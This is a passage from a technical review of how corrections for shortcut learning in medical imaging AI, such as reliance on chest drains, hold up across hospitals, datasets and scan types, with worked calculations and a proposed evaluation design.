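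A model can pass the broken-link test because it has learned to ignore drains specifically, and it may then rely more on another cue. Once the drain no longer reduces the training error, the model's errors on patients with drains grow, which makes any other cue that predicts their diagnosis more useful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Methods that reduced a classifier's reliance on one cue tended to increase its reliance on the other.

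Passing the new-cue test doesn't guarantee success at a new hospital either. A model free of shortcuts can still fail there if the X-rays are blurrier or the radiologists use a label differently. Conversely, a model that relies on drains may fail the broken-link test but do well at a new hospital, because hospitals everywhere use drains.

A new kind of scan can show different signs of disease. A model that reads the lung's edge reliably on X-rays from any hospital may never have learned what disease looks like in the abdomen. If it fails on abdominal scans, the cause may be that gap in knowledge rather than a shortcut.

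The next table places the earlier corrections by the test they passed, at least in part.

| Test | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Koebler and colleagues' VLM critic | Worst-group accuracy rose on skin and knee images |
| Broken link | Fel and colleagues' scoring agent | It matched balanced training, though barely above chance |
| Broken link | Pahde and colleagues' penalty on an internal direction | Most of the accuracy lost to an added cue returned |
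| Broken link | Müller and Berens's rebalancing | AUC stayed high when the link with sex reversed |
| Broken link | Fay and colleagues' MIMM-X | It far outscored an uncorrected network with two links reversed |
| Broken link | Varma and colleagues' RaVL | Worst-group accuracy rose after retraining |
| New cue | Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse | Accuracy rose sharply on cues absent from training |
| New hospital or dataset | Xue and colleagues' cross-modal reflection | Accuracy rose on five unfamiliar datasets, mainly because of one |
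| New hospital or dataset | MIRA | It beat its base model on benchmarks outside its public training sources |
| New hospital or dataset | RefleXNet | One clinical measure rose slightly and another fell |
| Close to new scan | MedCausalX | It led on three new datasets, but had seen a few images of these types |
| Close to new scan | VRRL | It improved on unfamiliar charts and larger mazes, not on scans |
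| None clearly | CORAL, the reward for changing an answer | Accuracy rose without a significant rise in visual reliance |

No correction appears under both "broken link" and "new hospital". The corrections with the best evidence of reducing a specific shortcut therefore have little evidence from other hospitals, and those tested on other datasets have not been shown to reduce a specific visual shortcut.

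### How much of a fall comes from the drains

Even when a model does worse at a new hospital, the overall result doesn't show why. Suppose a model has the following invented results on patients with a pneumothorax.

| | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a drain | 80% | 10% |
| Sensitivity with a drain | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 70% | 55% |
| Overall sensitivity | 86% | 58% |

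If $d$ is the share of cases with a drain, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the sensitivities with and without one, the overall sensitivity is

$$S=d\,s_1+(1-d)\,s_0.$$

Sensitivity falls by 28 points for two reasons. Fewer patients have a drain, and the model does worse in both groups. To measure the first effect, one can change the drain rate and keep the group sensitivities fixed. With the home hospital's sensitivities, the result is

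$$(0.80-0.10)\times(90-70)=14\text{ points},$$

and with the new hospital's sensitivities it is

$$(0.80-0.10)\times(85-55)=21\text{ points}.$$

Both answers are correct. They differ by 7 points ($0.70\times10$) because the drain rate changed at the new hospital and the gap between the groups also widened, from 20 to 30 points. A report that gives a single figure should therefore say which hospital's sensitivities it uses. The change in the drain rate accounts for half to three quarters of the fall, and worse performance within the groups accounts for the remaining 14 or 7 points.

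Now suppose a corrected model has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups at home and 70% in both groups at the new hospital. Its sensitivity is six points lower than the original model's at home (80% against 86%) and 12 points higher at the new hospital (70% against 58%). The drain rate no longer affects its sensitivity, so the ten-point fall between hospitals has other causes, such as different machines, and doesn't mean the correction for drains failed.

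The calculation doesn't prove that the original model used the drains, since patients with and without a drain may differ in other ways.

### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether corrections hold at a different hospital. It concerns age, sex and race, which a model can use as cues for disease. The team (not the one behind SpuriVerse) trained 3,456 image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR for four tasks: pneumothorax, effusion, enlarged heart and "no finding". Some had ordinary training, and others had corrections that gave rare groups more weight or removed demographic information from the network's features.

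Fairness was measured as the gap between two groups in the rate of the error that would most harm patients. For a disease, this is the share of real cases the model misses. For "no finding", it is the share of ill patients the model calls healthy. With ordinary training, some gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 were as large as 30 percentage points.

The corrections worked at the original hospital, where several closed the gap between groups with almost no loss of AUC. However, fairer models often did worse on other measures. For "no finding", their predicted probabilities matched the true rates less evenly across groups.

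Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In every case, models with a higher AUC on the original data also tended to have a higher AUC on the new data. Fairness was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, the correlation between fairness on the original data and on the new data was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It was almost perfect for effusion and age ($R=0.98$), but $-0.50$ for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so the models that were fairest on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data.

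One example shows how a gap can appear. If $G$ is the gap between two groups and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in their error rates after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{home}}+(\Delta_1-\Delta_2).$$

The researchers trained a "no finding" classifier on CheXpert, where it wrongly labeled about equal shares of ill women and ill men as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of about three points that the CheXpert results would not have revealed.

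A hospital usually has to choose a model before it has results from its own patients. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, Yang and colleagues got fairer results on data from elsewhere when they chose the model whose features contained the least information about patients' demographic group, rather than the model with the smallest gap between groups on the original data. By this standard, the best correction was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the main network's features and the main network is trained to prevent it. A likely reason is that a model can't use demographic information its features don't contain, at any hospital, whereas a small gap on the original data may depend on conditions where those data were collected.

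The evidence for this rule is weaker than its p-values make it look. The smallest is about $10^{-117}$, but the tests seem to compare bootstrap samples, which are repeated random draws from the same 42 results. Drawing more samples would make the p-values smaller without adding any patients. The researchers also say they chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original threshold might see different gaps.

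Brown and colleagues found for acne that unequal error rates don't prove a model is using a shortcut. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that demographic attributes can cause disease, and that a model should then use them to the extent that they matter. Their results show that a correction can fail on data from elsewhere, but not how often a correction for a drain or a marker would fail.

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* is a possible counterexample. It describes image generators and classifiers trained on 201,055 X-rays from CheXpert, with ChestX-ray14 as the outside test, and reports that generated images made the classifiers fairer on the outside data. This doesn't contradict the mixed correlations, since some corrections may transfer even if fairness on the original data can't reliably predict which ones.

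All of these models were image classifiers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a chest X-ray VLM on five international datasets and finds that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The differences between groups were larger than in radiologists' diagnoses. VLMs therefore have the problem too, but these results don't establish that the same corrections would help them.

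### Transfer across four radiology datasets

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tested both the image side of these models and how they match images with text. For the image side, they trained small networks on labels from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection and tested them on CheXpert. One network had first learned from labelled everyday photographs, and the other from unlabelled chest X-rays using a self-supervised method called BYOL.

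| Starting point | AUC on CheXpert, only the output layer trained | AUC on CheXpert, last block also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Unlabelled X-rays | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Starting from X-rays was better in both cases, but the advantage shrank from five points to three when more of the network could adapt. The researchers no longer had the results of individual runs, so they don't claim that either difference is statistically significant.

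They also tried using adversarial training to make NIH and CheXpert images indistinguishable to the network. The AUC on CheXpert rose early and then fell as they increased the adversarial pressure. This experiment removed different information and measured a different outcome from the fairness study, where adversarial training succeeded, so the two results need not conflict. A method could narrow the gap between groups and still lower accuracy, particularly if the features that distinguish two hospitals overlap with signs of disease.

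The trade-off appeared again when Bouaziz and colleagues examined OpenI, a collection of X-rays with reports. A simple classifier could predict which part of the collection an image came from using the network's features alone. The method that removed most of this information also reduced performance the most. The labels for the parts came from folder names, and the researchers avoid calling the parts hospitals. The experiment measures what the features encode, but not whether any diagnosis depended on that information.

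For the matching task, Bouaziz and colleagues trained image and text encoders on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested whether they could find the right text for each image. On OpenI, the right entry was among the top ten of 6,800 about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance. The figure was only about 0.25% on PadChest itself, so the encoders had hardly learned the task and there was little to transfer. This weakens the paper's conclusion that exact matching did not transfer well. The score also counts a different entry with the same wording as an error.

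Other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. In a supplementary test of 13 architectures on CheXpert, every average AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52, about what guessing would give. The test used a different set of labels from the main comparison, but networks trained on X-rays should still do better than that. The ranking of the two starting points is plausible, but other teams should try to reproduce it before developers rely on it.

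Larger models may not solve the problem. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical image tasks, reports inconsistent results across datasets even for larger models and those adapted to medicine.

### Higher scores on one dataset and lower scores on another

Reinforcement learning could make a model worse elsewhere if it rewards habits that work only on one kind of data. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, report such a case. They trained ChexReason, a small chest X-ray model based on MedGemma-4B, in two stages:

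1. The model learned to reproduce 2,000 written explanations of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Gemini 2.5 wrote these after receiving the correct labels, and radiologists reviewed a sample to improve the instructions.
2. The researchers used GRPO on another 1,000 X-rays. If $Y$ is the set of correct labels and $\hat Y$ the model's set, the simpler of two rewards they tried was based on the overlap $|Y\cap\hat Y|/|Y\cup\hat Y|$.

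They tested the model on 518 X-rays from CheXpert and 488 from the NIH. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. The CheXpert average covers 14 labels and the NIH average only nine, so the middle column shows the CheXpert average for the same nine.

| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, 9 labels | NIH, 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
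| After learning from explanations | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B, from NVIDIA | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

Reinforcement learning raised the CheXpert score by 23% (from 0.282 to 0.346) and cut the NIH score by 19% (from 0.299 to 0.243). Berger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves benchmark results but worsens transfer to other hospitals, and that the model had learned hospital-independent features from the explanations.

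The 23% gain on CheXpert depends heavily on the choice of labels. On the nine labels that both tests share, the gain is only about 4%. Roughly two thirds of the full gain comes from "lung opacity", which is not in the NIH test and whose F1 rose from 0.161 to 0.743. Performance on NIH data still falls, but the evidence for a trade-off is much weaker.

All the training images came from MIMIC-CXR, so the CheXpert and NIH tests both used images from other hospitals. But only CheXpert uses the same system of labels as the training data. A model that learned what terms such as "lung opacity" mean in that system could improve on CheXpert and get worse on the NIH's labels without relying on any feature of a hospital's images.

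Another explanation is that reinforcement learning undid much of the first stage. Both of ChexReason's average scores ended up close to the original MedGemma's, as did many of its CheXpert scores for individual labels, including lung opacity (0.743 against 0.748) and pneumonia (0.400 for both).

Pneumothorax accounts for most of the first stage's gain on NIH data. The original model's F1 score for pneumothorax on this data was zero, which rose to 0.416 after the explanation stage and fell to 0.317 after reinforcement learning. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most pneumothorax cases in this collection had a drain, so the model may have learned to recognise either collapsed lungs or drains. Comparing cases with and without a drain could distinguish the two, but Berger and colleagues did not do this.

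The researchers cite NV-Reason-CXR-3B as a second example because it scored far lower on NIH data than on CheXpert. But they tested only the finished model, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the drop. Even with this drop, it scored about as well on NIH data as the best version of their own model.

### Training a model on its own failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, studied another way a correction can seem more general than it is. They collected questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. Each item was a pair of yes-or-no questions about one everyday photograph, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether it is below it. The two questions had opposite answers, and the model had to get both right.

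In a sample of 100 failures, only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. Qi and Wang therefore had three other models answer each question from the image, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both stored answers. They trained on 12,000 verified pairs mixed with 12,000 "replay" examples, general tasks meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

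The model then got 82.8% of the held-out failures right, up from 10.0%. This gain doesn't measure improvement in vision alone, because the failures had patterns in their wording and the trained model had learned some of them. A classifier that received only the question text got 73.2% right, and the trained model still got 47.5% of the pairs right when a black image replaced the photograph.

For a better test, one of the researchers labelled 747 pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The pairs came from the whole pool, not just from failures. In 244 of them, the wording pointed to the wrong answer, so those 244 serve as a broken-link test for the text-side shortcut.

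| Training | Held-out failures | Pairs from the whole pool | Pairs with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| Replay examples only | 9.9% | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| Random verified pairs and replay | 73.4% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Unverified failures and replay | 76.0% | 80.8% | 57.4% |
| Verified failures and replay | 82.8% | 92.4% | 82.4% |

Training on verified failures improved overall accuracy by five points, but training on random verified pairs helped almost as much, so selecting the model's failures added little. Training on unverified failures did serious harm, even though the model seemed to improve on the held-out failures.

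The averages also combine a real gain with a new shortcut. Accuracy on questions about position rose from 66.7% to 96.8%, and the rise was just as clear when the wording was misleading, so the model must have been using the image. But accuracy on negated questions about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Such questions were rare in the training data, and the model had apparently learned an answer that suited negated questions about objects that were present.

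Qi and Wang then moved further from the training data:

- With reworded position questions, accuracy was 87.3%. This was below the 96.8% for the original wording but far above the untrained model's 62.0%.
- On new photographs of one object under another, the share with both yes-or-no questions answered correctly collapsed from 84.5% to 26.4%. When the model could choose among captions for the same photographs, it picked the right one every time.
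- On a task with two images, which the training had not covered, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6%.

The results on new photographs suggest that the model could still tell "under" from "on" but that training had disrupted how it answered one form of question. Similarly, a corrected VLM in a hospital could answer direct questions about a pneumothorax well but write worse reports.

On the two-image task, the model that received only replay examples fell slightly further, to 48.4%, so the repair data were not needed to cause the loss. The original model usually described both images before choosing, while the trained model answered in a word or two. Asking the trained model to describe the images before choosing recovered 10.7 points on average.

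These results come from one model and everyday images. Most of the control conditions, including random pairs, used only one training run. But the study includes comparisons that nearly all the medical studies of trained reflection lack.

### A design that would isolate a correction's effect

To find out what a correction for chest drains contributes, researchers could start from one VLM and make four versions of it:

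1. The original model.
2. A version with the same extra images, correct answers and number of training steps, but no correction.
3. A version with a scrambled correction, for example a penalty on random regions or written checks taken from other patients.
4. A version with the real correction.

Comparing the last two shows whether the content of the correction matters. For trained reflection, the researchers should also test the final version with its checks switched off, since VRRL found that training can improve answers even when a model no longer revises them. Each version needs several training runs.

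The researchers would then need X-rays from the home hospital and at least one other, with labels for both the disease and the drain. At each hospital they could edit the drain out of an X-ray and ask the same question again. For model $m$ at hospital $h$, the effect of the drain is

$$e_{m,h}=P(\text{"pneumothorax"}\mid\text{drain})-P(\text{"pneumothorax"}\mid\text{drain removed}),$$

and the effect of the correction is

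$$E_h=e_{\text{scrambled},h}-e_{\text{corrected},h}.$$

Suppose that at the original hospital, removing the drain from the image lowers the rate of "pneumothorax" answers by 30 points in the scrambled version and 5 points in the corrected one. At the new hospital, the rate falls by 30 and 10 points. The correction therefore reduces the drain's effect by 25 points at the original hospital and 20 at the new one, so four fifths of the reduction carries over. This can be true even if overall accuracy falls at the new hospital for other reasons. To control for traces of the editing, the researchers should also fill in a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image.

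A model that always answers "no pneumothorax" would have a drain effect of zero, so researchers also need the accuracy for each combination of disease and drain. They can then calculate every model's sensitivity at the same drain rate and separate the two parts of any fall in sensitivity. They should choose all settings and thresholds using only data from the home hospital, because tuning them on the new hospital's labels would make the correction seem to transfer better than it does.

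The groups must also be large enough. Detecting an improvement in sensitivity from 55% to 65% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 370 cases in each of two independent samples. Having both models read the same X-rays can reduce this number, but it would still be far more than the 25 patients per group in Fel and colleagues' test. If 10% of a hospital's pneumothorax patients have a drain, finding 370 with one would take about 3,700 patients. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their images and report their results separately.

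A new-cue test can use the same X-rays if someone also labels another cue that the correction did not target, such as heart-monitor leads. If the leads had a larger effect on the model after the correction for drains, that would be the kind of substitution that Li and colleagues found. The new-scan test should come last and should use only scans that the original model can already read, since otherwise a failure would not show whether the correction held.
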